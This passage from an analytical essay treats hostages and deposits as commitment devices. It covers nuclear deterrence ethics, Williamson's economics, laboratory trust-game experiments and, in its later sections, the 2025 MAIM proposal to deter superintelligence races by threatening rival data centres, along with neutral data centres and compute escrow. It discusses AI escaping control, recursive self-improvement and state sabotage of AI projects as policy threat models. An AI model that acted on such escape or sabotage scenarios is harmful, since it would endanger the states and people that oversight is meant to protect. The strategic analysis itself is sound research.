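The visitors might not add much to the penalty, since a government prepared to lose tens of millions of people in retaliation would probably not stop for a few thousand more. They would matter most if that government expected to destroy the enemy's weapons and escape retaliation, because its citizens abroad would still die. James's idea of sending officials' relatives was a better way to influence leaders who cared more about their families than about strangers. But either government could send people it could spare, as some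 givers of hostages had done in antiquity, or call its citizens home before attacking. A sudden recall would give some warning, though it might start a panic. Neither government adopted Smail's programme.

### The objection to holding civilians hostage

Fred Iklé, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Nixon and Ford, attacked the arrangement in a 1973 essay. He wrote that it rested on a form of warfare condemned since the Dark Ages, "the mass killing of hostages", and that phrases such as "assured destruction" hid this from the people who planned it (passages reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?*, 2011). He also thought deterrence offered no protection against an accident, an unauthorised launch or a leader who no longer cared about survival.

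Moral philosophers and theologians developed the first complaint, that nuclear deterrence threatens millions of people to influence a few leaders, whereas criminal law threatens the offender. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars. Drivers would be more careful, and perhaps no baby would be hurt, but using the babies this way would still be wrong. The philosopher Michael Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that people under nuclear threat, unlike Ramsey's babies, can live ordinary lives. Walzer still considered the threat immoral, but thought that states might have to rely on it while they looked for something better.

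Another defence is that governments had no real alternative. Spurgeon Keeny and Wolfgang Panofsky argued in *Nuclear weapons in the 1980s* that mutual assured destruction (MAD) described the situation both countries were in, whatever strategy they adopted, because defences could not prevent devastation and nobody could be sure of keeping a nuclear war limited. This is a good answer to the claim that a change of doctrine would have made the cities safe. It does not justify deliberately targeting cities, since a government can have the ability to kill civilians without planning to do so.

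Iklé proposed missile defences, accurate weapons that could spare civilians, and an end to plans for immediate retaliation. The first two conflict with Schelling's condition. Defences can stop a retaliation weakened by a first strike, and a weapon accurate enough to spare a city may be accurate enough to destroy a missile in its silo. The third fits the condition well, because a government confident that its weapons would survive could take time to check whether a warning was false. A few decades without nuclear war are weak evidence that deterrence works, because nuclear war is a rare disaster, and Iklé attributed much of that peace to luck.

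Smail's volunteers would have agreed to go, but the people living in the cities never had that choice. Meadows (1986) wrote that with 50,000 nuclear weapons in the world, everyone was a hostage of the men who controlled them. Americans could vote for the senators who approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Soviet citizens had no comparable say, and neither did people in other countries, many of whom would have died from the fallout.

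## Economic models and experiments on posting hostages, since 1983

Companies face a milder version of the commitment problem. They can sue each other, but lawsuits are slow, and no contract covers everything that might go wrong over twenty years. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson distinguished the commitments firms make to support trade from the threats they use against rivals, and called the former arguably more fundamental. He added in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) that firms widely use the economic equivalent of hostages, and that regulators had repeatedly made mistakes because they did not recognise these hostages.

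### Why a customer might post a hostage

In Williamson's model, a supplier can use general-purpose equipment, which could also serve other customers, or specialised equipment, which makes the product more cheaply but is worthless if the customer cancels. The customer orders first and decides whether to take delivery later, when it knows what the product is worth to it.

Suppose the product will turn out to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the customer, with every value equally likely. The specialised equipment costs $15, and making the product costs another $20. If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even. At that price the customer cancels half the time, so the supplier receives $25 on average, which just covers the equipment and an average of $10 in production costs. The high price is wasteful because a customer who values the product at $30 will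 cancel, even though the supplier could make it for $20.

Now suppose the customer agrees to forfeit $15 to the supplier if it cancels. The supplier can cut the price to $35 and still break even. The customer will take delivery whenever the product is worth more than $20, because any loss on the purchase is then smaller than the $15 forfeit. The customer's average gain rises from $12.50 to $17. The customer, the giver here, therefore has a selfish reason to post the hostage.

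### Expropriation and the ugly princess

A supplier that holds a customer's money as a hostage may try to keep it even if the customer has done nothing wrong, which Williamson calls expropriation. This risk counts against using money, though it seems the ideal hostage because both sides value it equally. The supplier might provoke a cancellation by withholding information or by doing only what the contract strictly requires. It might also claim to have bought specialised equipment when it bought something cheaper. Even an honest supplier can use the deposit as leverage when the two sides haggle over the gaps that long contracts always leave.

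One remedy is to choose a hostage that the giver values highly and the holder hardly values. Williamson imagines a king who is known to cherish two daughters equally and must send one as a hostage. The king should send the ugly one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. Friedman's rice buyer does the same by leaving a son instead of cash.

However, such a hostage compensates no one. Williamson recommends the ugly princess only when the holder wants evidence of the giver's reliability and does not expect to need compensation. Suppose the customer in the example above forfeits something that it values at $15 but that the supplier cannot use. The supplier must then recover its losses through the price, which rises from $35 to $40. The customer's average gain drops from $17 to about $13, barely more than it would get with no hostage.

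### Exposing assets on both sides

Two firms can avoid handing anything over if each invests in equipment that is useful mainly for trading with the other. Each firm keeps its own equipment, so neither can seize the other's, but both lose much of their investment if the trade ends.

Trading in both directions also changes what each firm gains by continuing. Suppose a unit sells for $2 and costs $1 to make. A firm that only buys will refuse a unit worth $1.99 to it. But if refusing would also end its own sales to the other firm, on which it earns $1 a unit, it will buy at a one-cent loss to keep those sales. The two firms need to be similarly exposed. If one has used general-purpose equipment, it will sometimes want to stop trading when the other wants to continue.

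Williamson's main example is the Canadian oil industry, where Imperial supplied Shell with petroleum products in the Maritime provinces in exchange for products in Montreal. Government investigators objected to such swaps in 1981, partly because the big companies would not supply a newcomer on good terms unless it had invested in its own refineries or distribution. An internal Gulf document compared this investment to a poker player's ante. The investigators thought the requirement kept competitors out, while Williamson thought it gave the big companies a reason to trust a newcomer. Both could be right, since an arrangement that makes it expensive to abandon a partner supports both cartels and honest trade.

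### The trust game with a hostage

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) reviews later theory using a trust game. The holder first decides whether to trust the giver. If the holder refuses, each gets 20. If the holder trusts the giver and the giver keeps its word, each gets 50. If the giver cheats, the giver gets 80 and the holder gets 0. The holder can foresee that the giver would cheat to get 80 rather than 50, so it refuses and both get 20.

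Raub then adds an earlier stage in which the giver may post a hostage worth K to it, which it loses only if the holder trusts it and it cheats. Cheating now yields 80 − K, so the giver keeps its word if 50 > 80 − K, or K > 30. If T is the giver's payoff from cheating and R its payoff from keeping its word, the general condition is

K > T − R.

The right-hand side is the gain from breach, so this is the earlier condition p × q × H ≥ G with detection and forfeiture certain. With a hostage of 40, cheating would yield only 40, so the holder can trust the giver and get 50. The giver also gets 50, instead of 20, so it will post the hostage voluntarily.

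Raub (2004) combined three functions of a hostage in a single model. A hostage can reduce the giver's incentive to cheat, signal the giver's type to the holder, and compensate the holder if the giver cheats. If the holder in the game receives the forfeited hostage and values it at 20 or more, it does at least as well by trusting a cheat as by refusing to trust anyone.

Raub illustrates these functions with an employer who pays to train a new employee, which makes the employee more attractive to other employers. The employee could sign a contract to repay some of the cost if they leave early, which would discourage leaving and compensate the employer. Or the employee could buy a house near the office. The employer would get nothing from the house if the employee left, but the purchase is some evidence that the employee plans to stay, because someone who expects a job offer in another city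 would lose more by buying.

Posting a hostage signals reliability only if it is less of a burden for a reliable giver than for an unreliable one. Otherwise, the hostage is no better evidence than the expensive gestures of restraint that Patell and Guest distrust, and it must be large enough to restrain even a giver that plans to cheat.

A larger hostage is not always better, though, because a giver that keeps its word may still lose it through bad luck or a false accusation. In a simplified version of Raub's model, e is the chance of such a loss and K is the hostage's value to the giver. Keeping its word then yields the giver 50 − e × K. For the hostage to work, this must be at least the 80 − K from cheating and at least the 20 from posting nothing, so K must lie between 30 / (1 − e) and 30 / e. If the chance of a wrongful loss is 10 per cent, any hostage worth between about 33 and 300 works.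 At 40 per cent the range shrinks to between 50 and 75, and above 50 per cent no hostage works, because one large enough to prevent cheating would be too risky to post.

### Deposits from many parties

A further problem with agreements among many countries is that each may hope to benefit from the others' efforts without joining. Gerber and Wichardt (2009) proposed a deposit scheme to address this in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, with climate treaties in mind.

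Suppose that five countries can each spend 100 on cutting emissions, and that every 100 spent brings each of the five a benefit of 40. If all contribute, each receives 200 and pays 100, a net gain of 100. But a country that contributes nothing while the other four pay gains 160. Each country is 60 better off not contributing, whatever the others do, so none contributes.

Under the scheme, every country first pays a deposit to a neutral institution. If all have paid, each gets its deposit back once it has contributed its share. A country that fails to contribute saves 60 but loses its deposit, so any deposit above 60 makes contributing the better choice. In Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, an earlier version of the paper, the general condition is

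d > (a − b) × c,

where d is the deposit, c is the country's agreed contribution, a is what each unit of it costs the country and b is the benefit the country gets back from that unit. Here a is 1, b is 0.4 and c is 100. If the institution caught only half of the countries that failed to contribute, the deposit would have to be more than 120.

If any country does not pay, the institution refunds everyone and the scheme lapses. This rule is essential because if the other four were willing to go ahead alone, the fifth could refuse to pay a deposit and collect its 160. Under the rule, its refusal would stop the scheme, so it has to choose between 100 with the scheme and 0 without it.

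The same rule makes the scheme fragile. A country that would gain less from the agreement than it has to contribute can block it for everyone, and a country well ahead in AI might be such a country. In a second stable outcome, nobody pays. A country that expects at least one other to stay out gains nothing by paying a deposit, and loses money if the institution keeps a small fee.

Each country must also fund its deposit and its contribution at the same time, which takes more than 160 in this example. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an ambitious target into small steps. If each country made ten contributions of 10, it would need a deposit of just over 6 for each step, and the institution could reuse it for the next.

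The institution does not need the power to collect fines, because it already holds the deposits. Gerber and Wichardt suggest the World Bank for this role. It would only have to resist demands to return forfeited deposits, and the countries could be required to prove that they had contributed.

### Hostages in the laboratory

*Hostages as a commitment device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) tested the theory with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) reported several more experiments.

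When both players can cheat, a hostage large enough to deter a player who expects cooperation may not deter one who expects to be cheated. Suppose that each gets 50 if both cooperate and 30 if both cheat, and that a player who cheats alone gets 60 and leaves the other with 0. Each posts a hostage worth 20, which it loses if it cheats. A player who expects cooperation will cooperate, because cooperating yields 50 and cheating yields 40. But a player who expects to be cheated will cheat, because cheating yields 10 and cooperating yields 0. Only a hostage worth more than 30 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases.

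In one experiment, 216 participants played several versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which they could post hostages. Making mutual cooperation an equilibrium, so that neither player could gain by deviating alone, was necessary but not enough to persuade them to post hostages. They reliably posted hostages and cooperated when this was also the safest choice, meaning the one with the least bad worst outcome. A charge for posting a hostage discouraged them significantly, but a bonus for posting one made no difference to cooperation.

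Compensating the holder also matters more than the simplest model suggests. In the basic trust game, the holder does not need to receive a forfeited hostage, because a rational giver will never forfeit it. But Raub concludes from the 1993 experiments, and from later ones by Chris Snijders and Vincent Buskens, that compensation strongly increases trust and cooperation. Holders apparently want protection in case the giver behaves less rationally than the theory assumes. This counts against the ugly princess, because the hostage that is safest from expropriation also reassures the holder least.

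Later researchers seem to have varied the original designs more often than they repeated them. In *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2017), players could choose how severely the other player could punish them. Participants learned to cooperate only when they had this option. They exposed themselves more, and cooperated more, when they could do so in small steps that depended on the other player's actions than when they had to choose a level once. In an earlier presentation of the work, Kopanyi-Peuker (2012) noted that gradual exposure also made it less common for one player to cooperate while the other cheated. But mutual cheating remained a possible equilibrium whether players chose their exposure gradually or all at once.

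*Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy* (Gambetta and Przepiorka, 2019) reports an experiment in which the players decided whether hostages were forfeited. The experiment builds on Schelling's story of a kidnapper who wants to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can earn the kidnapper's trust by confessing to a crime, because the kidnapper could then report it.

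The researchers recruited 186 students in Bologna and paired them with different partners for a series of joint ventures. A student who stayed out got €4.50. If both partners took part, a coin toss gave one of them control of the money, and that student could share it, for €6.50 each, or take €8.50 and leave the other with a loss of €1. After eight rounds, the researchers labelled the 94 students who had chosen to cheat at least three times "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". In some of the later sessions, a student who knew that a partner was a hawk could pay €0.50 to impose a €4 penalty on them. Cheating gained a student only €2, so the penalty was large enough to deter cheating if the other student was likely to impose it.

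Without penalties, hawks mostly cheated each other. With penalties, pairs of hawks who had both chosen to reveal their labels cooperated about as often as pairs of doves. But most hawks hid their labels, especially when penalties were possible, and the few who revealed them may have been unusually shrewd or unusually willing to cooperate. In sessions where the computer revealed every label, which removes this selection problem, penalties still increased cooperation between hawks, but hawks still cooperated much less than doves.

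*Pledging one's trustworthiness through gifts* (Danese and Mittone, 2022) reports an experiment in which 120 students in Trento played 20 rounds of a trust game. Some could first give their partner a token, such as an eraser or a Monopoly banknote. Givers lost the token however they later behaved, so it was a sunk cost rather than a hostage. Students paired with strangers sent significantly more money after receiving a token. But giving one did not predict how much a student would return, and in about a third of cases among strangers the token seemed to be bait.

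### Tests of deposit schemes

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested a scheme much like Gerber and Wichardt's. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before they chose how much to contribute. Members who contributed as promised got their deposits back. If too few people joined, those who had paid received a refund and everyone played the game without enforcement.

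The groups achieved nearly all the available gains when the agreement required everyone to join, but deposits were far less effective, and sometimes made matters worse, when it could go ahead with only some of them. Other experiments support requiring everyone to join. McEvoy and co-authors (2008) let members break their promises and made them pay for their own enforcement. This reduced total contributions, but contributions rose significantly when the agreement required full participation. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports that enforcing members' promises improved compliance only if participation could also be enforced.

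In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) found that deposits remained highly effective when participants were unsure how much the group would benefit. Even deposits too small to deter a selfish player helped. They think that paying a deposit helps people coordinate, perhaps because each can see that the others are serious. This is encouraging for climate treaties, but the laboratory results don't prove that deposits worked because participants feared losing them. That reassurance might not stop a government with a great deal to gain from cheating, even if it was enough for students.

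### Conditions that experimenters supply

In a typical deposit experiment, the researchers see every contribution, keep the deposit of anyone who cheats and return everyone else's, so detection and forfeiture are certain and there is no risk of expropriation. Real holders have been less dependable. Rome, for example, kept the Syrian prince Demetrius for years after his country had paid its indemnity. An institution that held deposits from rival states would need staff, bank accounts and a headquarters, and the governments hosting these could put pressure on it. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's experiment, students themselves decided whether to punish each other, but the decision cost them 50 cents and carried no risk of retaliation.

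Participants also know the payoffs, because the researchers tell them. If the gain from breach is 60, everyone knows that a deposit of 61 is enough. Governments have to estimate each other's gains, and each has a reason to understate its own so that it can post less. A country that privately expects to gain 300 by breaking an agreement would willingly post 61, and might propose that figure itself. The 2017 experiment made the benefits of cooperation uncertain, which is a different problem from one player hiding how much it could gain by cheating.

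The stakes also usually stay the same from one round to the next. Suppose a country posts a deposit of 90 when it would gain 60 from breach, and that gain then doubles every year. The deposit will be too small after about seven months. A bond posted by an AI company could become inadequate in the same way. Gerber and Wichardt's small steps would let the parties set a new deposit at each step, but they would have to do so before the gain exceeded the old one, and a party that had decided to cheat could decline to pay the next deposit.

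## Deterrence by threatening AI data centres, proposed in 2025

The United States and China each own large, fragile data centres that the other could attack, although no institution holds deposits from them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that this vulnerability could deter a race for superintelligence, much as exposed cities had deterred nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They reasoned that a state should not bid for sole control of superintelligence, because it should expect its rivals to disable the project.

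### Why rivals would disable a project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, because they would see it as a threat to their survival whether or not the rival could control the result. A rival that kept control might develop weapons that left every other state at its mercy, while losing control would put everyone in danger.

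The main danger described in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. In the paper's example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at about 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole became only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a lead of a few months might become decisive.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the major powers, without any treaty. The largest data centres are easy to see from above, and nobody can currently defend them against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the work in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are analysing a form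 of deterrence, not advocating attacks. They hope the standoff will be temporary, ending with AI improving AI slowly under international supervision and an agreement to share the benefits.

In this basic version no state has promised anything, so the data centres are exposed assets that are not part of any agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any moratorium that is not backed by a threat of force.

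### Which measures are voluntary exposure

Some of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues recommend to keep the standoff stable would have states deliberately leave themselves open to attack. The clearest example is an understanding not to fortify large data centres, which they compare to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. One defender of the scheme, replying to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, adds that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated in a few places even if they no longer needed to. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would give a rival some control over a working data centre.

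Openness about what runs in a data centre exposes information. Inspectors, or AI systems that examine code on site and report only whether it complies, could help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. This would raise p, the chance of detection, and make attacks on harmless sites less likely.

An owner that built its data centres far from cities would give up whatever protection it gets from having civilians nearby, though the data centres would be no easier to hit. A rival would be more willing to strike if it could do so without killing thousands of people, which raises q. The aim is to put only machines at risk, unlike in the nuclear standoff, where people were the hostages.

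Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures that do not expose any assets. They want states to declare how they would escalate, from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. They also want states to get better at disabling projects by cyberattack, so that they need not use missiles, and to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments.

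In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney argues that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want AI companies to adopt the very highest level of computer security, because rivals need to be able to monitor the companies and carry out successful cyberattacks on them. But a company that leaves itself open to sabotage by a foreign government is probably also open to theft by that government.

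### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

A state that tries to build superintelligence mainly risks losing the project, whereas a state that starts a nuclear war risks its own destruction. By the same calculation as for a garrison, the threat deters only if rivals' chance of stopping the project is at least G / (G + C), where G is the value of success and C is the loss if they disable it. If G is 1,000 and C is 100, they need about a 91 per cent chance. In Cold War Berlin, even a slim chance of nuclear war might have been enough to deter an attack.

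Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) went further in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, arguing that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it. If so, C is close to zero and only near-certain sabotage would deter. This overstates the problem if a state that does not bid for dominance can keep running profitable AI services, because a bid would put those services at risk. However, inspections are partly meant to help attackers spare those services, and the more precisely attackers aim, the less the state loses.

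Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong test. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't depend on surviving a first strike or on the victim knowing who carried out the sabotage. The distinction is fair, and it makes MAIM resemble the 1946 plan for atomic plants, which also relied on reducing the gain from breach. But because MAIM punishes so little, the sabotage has to succeed nearly every time.

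Schelling's condition is that a state must not be able to rescue its hostage by breaking the promise. This may hold early in a race, because sabotaging a rival's data centre would not normally prevent the rival from sabotaging the attacker's. The condition could fail later because, as Mazarr points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block the attack.

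Waiting is also more dangerous than it was in the Cold War. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations with a formal model. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a chance π of disarming the enemy, and failure costs the attacker D. Leaving aside the cost of mounting the strike, it pays only if the prize is worth more than

(1 − π) × D / π.

With π at 10 per cent and D at 1,000, the prize must exceed 9,000 to justify acting first. This assumes that a state that waits is safe, as it roughly was when both sides could retaliate. In an AI race, a state that waits may be dominated by the winner, or ruined along with the winner if the AI escapes control. If waiting carried an expected loss of 800, a prize of just over 1,000 would be enough. The model concerns the decision to race, but a state deciding whether to sabotage a rival faces similar pressure.

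### Whether rivals could see a bid in time

A missile launch is a single event that satellites and radars can detect, whereas progress towards superintelligence has no obvious threshold. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes how this allows salami tactics, in which a state advances in steps too small to provoke a response. Companies already use AI to speed up their own research, and the speedup may increase so smoothly that no particular month looks like the start of recursive self-improvement. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less than they do. Developers can also add abilities to a model after training it.

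In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch but may be poor measures of progress. Better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1, for example, surprised American officials and developers because it needed much less money and equipment than its American competitors. Work spread over a dozen or more laboratories is hard to follow, and a state could use disinformation to hide its progress.

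A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service and provoke an American attack, or the United States might miss a new kind of model until it was too late. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose that one large project in fifty is a bid for dominance, and that spies flag 90 per cent of the bids but also 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Among 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 of the 20 bids and 98 of the 980 ordinary ones, so about five alarms in six would be false. Each government would also have a reason to attack first, because it would know that the other might act on a false alarm. Rehman and colleagues, quoted by Mazarr, feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

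Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line because, in most projections, it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that deterrence can work without precise lines. For example, American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. States could also clarify their limits through talks or, if those failed, through the first small acts of sabotage.

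The comparison with cyberattacks only partly supports the proposal. A government knows when its power grid has gone down, even if it has never said exactly how much damage it would tolerate, but it may not know when a rival has started a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be far more dangerous.

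### What would survive an attack

Destroying a data centre could leave an AI project's researchers, methods and copies of its models intact. MIRI notes that developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it might have reached. In two series of war games that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. Critics at RAND doubt that either country could hit the other's hundreds of relevant targets without nuclear weapons.

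In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that sabotage might gain only a few months and questions what those months would be worth. Their value probably depends on how close the race is. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay could have erased the American lead. The same delay would matter much less against a rival two years ahead. Erasing a lead also would not necessarily stop the race, because the side that carried out the sabotage may use the time to pull ahead.

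Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would still be useful even if it only slowed a determined state. That state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods for fear of provoking an attack.

### Dispersal and hardening

An owner that no longer wants to be exposed could train models across many sites, build underground, conceal its progress or threaten massive retaliation for any attack. Building underground is slow and expensive, but training methods that work across scattered sites could make the buildings less important. *Against racing to AGI*, a paper from July 2025, supports much of the case for MAIM but warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat. It calls that situation dangerously unstable.

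Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening itself as a warning sign. They argue that a state that fortified its data centres and refused inspections would be revealing hostile intentions, and that other states could then consider stronger measures. But a state that only feared an attack might do the same.

Several RAND researchers recommend protecting AI assets rather than deliberately exposing them. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and protect their own so that an attack would fail anyway. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains a sudden and decisive lead, and his plan suits that scenario. If he is wrong, well-protected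 data centres would leave other countries with few ways to stop the leader.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The likely targets belong to nuclear powers. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless. Even a cyberattack might be too risky because, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging one. North Korea, as Mowshowitz points out, built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it, even though a bomb programme is much easier to recognise than a bid for superintelligence.

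The political scientist James Fearon questions whether the prize is as large as MAIM assumes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would probably not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because the operation would be very complex and impossible to test. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off computer networks. If he is right, G is smaller, so a bid is easier to deter, but rivals also have less reason to risk war over it. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe, so a groundless fear of a decisive breakthrough could still start a war.

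Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely.

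### What an agreed limit would change

MAIM looks more useful as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. A treaty could define a forbidden act that inspectors can check, such as a training run above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. With inspectors on site, nobody would have to threaten an attack to find out what was happening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states could deliberately increase their ability to observe and sabotage each other's projects.

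An agreement could also protect a state that complies. In a standoff without one, a government that holds back has no assurance that its rivals will do the same or leave its data centres alone. Rivals might disable them for commercial advantage or at the start of a war over Taiwan. Every measure that makes a data centre easier to disable increases this risk of expropriation. A treaty could at least define compliance and start with small penalties, such as a temporary shutdown through a joint off-switch. Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), proposed in 2026, would build the means of disabling chips into the agreement itself.

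Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM's inspections and graduated threats as "scaffolding" for such agreements, and think fear of sabotage would lead wary governments to negotiate. That is plausible for two countries with similar amounts to lose. Russia, however, has a weak AI industry and therefore few data centres to expose. It could threaten American projects while putting little of its own at risk, so a treaty that included Russia would require it to give some other hostage.

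## Computing power held in neutral territory or in escrow

A state could back a promise by moving some of its chips to a country that neither side controls, instead of leaving its data centres at home open to attack. If the state broke its promise, the host could cut off the chips' electricity, so nobody would have to bomb a nuclear-armed state to punish it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a neutral data centre. A third state or an international institution is in charge of it, and both sides inspect and monitor the building and everything in it.

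### How a neutral data centre would work

A neutral data centre would mainly be used to check whether states were keeping an agreement. Suppose China wants to show the United States that a training run stayed within a limit, without revealing the model or its data. During the run, China's own data centre would send out cryptographic commitments, short codes that would expose any later change to the records. China would then send the encrypted records to the neutral data centre, where software would compare them with the codes and run American tests on them. Both governments would learn whether China had complied, without the Americans seeing the model or the Chinese seeing the tests.

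The idea is slightly older. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could re-run part of a state's declared work in a data centre that all parties trusted. They thought most methods of this kind needed years of research. Harack and colleagues say that construction could begin immediately but admit that some security problems have no publicly known solution.

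In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave the neutral data centre unless both sides agreed. The host would ideally be a country without strong ties to either. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device in the building that could store data, to keep its secrets from an intruder. These arrangements could not physically stop the host from sending in soldiers, just as a diplomatic agreement cannot stop a country from storming an embassy.

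Harack and colleagues think the host would gain little power from a data centre used only for checking, especially if there were others elsewhere. A host with a large share of the world's compute would be in a much stronger position.

### What a state would lose by leaving

States could also train and run their own AI models in neutral data centres. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to watch and could check a model without moving it. Harack and colleagues add that a state with chips there would lose at least some of its compute if it left the agreement. The chips would therefore serve as a hostage while remaining available for the state's daily use.

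Suppose a state has 1,000 units of compute and keeps 300 of them in neutral territory. If it breaks the agreement, it loses those 300 and has 700 left. This may also reduce what it gains from the breach. If a forbidden project needs 800 units to finish before rivals can respond, the state can no longer finish it in time. But Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that better algorithms may quickly reduce the compute a project needs. If the requirement drops to 600, the 700 units at home are enough.

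The strength of the penalty also depends on what happens to the other side's chips. Suppose that two rivals each have 1,000 units of computing power and keep 300 of them abroad, and that a breach leads to the destruction of all 600. Both are left with 700, so the cheat has lost nothing relative to its rival, and a government that cares mainly about its lead might accept that. The penalty would be more effective if the host shut down only the cheat's chips and kept the victim's running. If each side had the right to destroy everything in the building, the cheat could destroy the victim's chips too. Harack and colleagues suggest such a right to protect secrets in a data centre used for verification, but it would be a poor fit for a large shared data centre.

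One proposal is for states to raise the share of their compute in neutral territory gradually and at the same pace. If two states with 1,000 units each moved 50 at a time, neither would ever have more than 50 units more at risk than the other. Laboratory participants also accepted more exposure when they could do so in small reciprocal steps. But the first few steps would secure very little, and AI might advance too quickly to leave time for many more.

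### Using chips in another country

A government that sends chips abroad could still use them, since companies already train AI models on chips in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trains AI systems for finance and science on about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider.

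American export controls restrict sales of such chips to China, but as of May 2026 they did not stop Chinese companies from renting them remotely. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that would let the government restrict such rentals.

The Chinese companies mostly rent these chips and have promised nothing in return, so the chips are not hostages. But the arrangement shows that a company can use chips held in another country. INF Tech can work from Shanghai, while Indonesia could cut the power and the owner of the data centre could close the account. An escrow for compute would also need to keep the chips in a different place from their user, and it would need an agreement about when the host may act.

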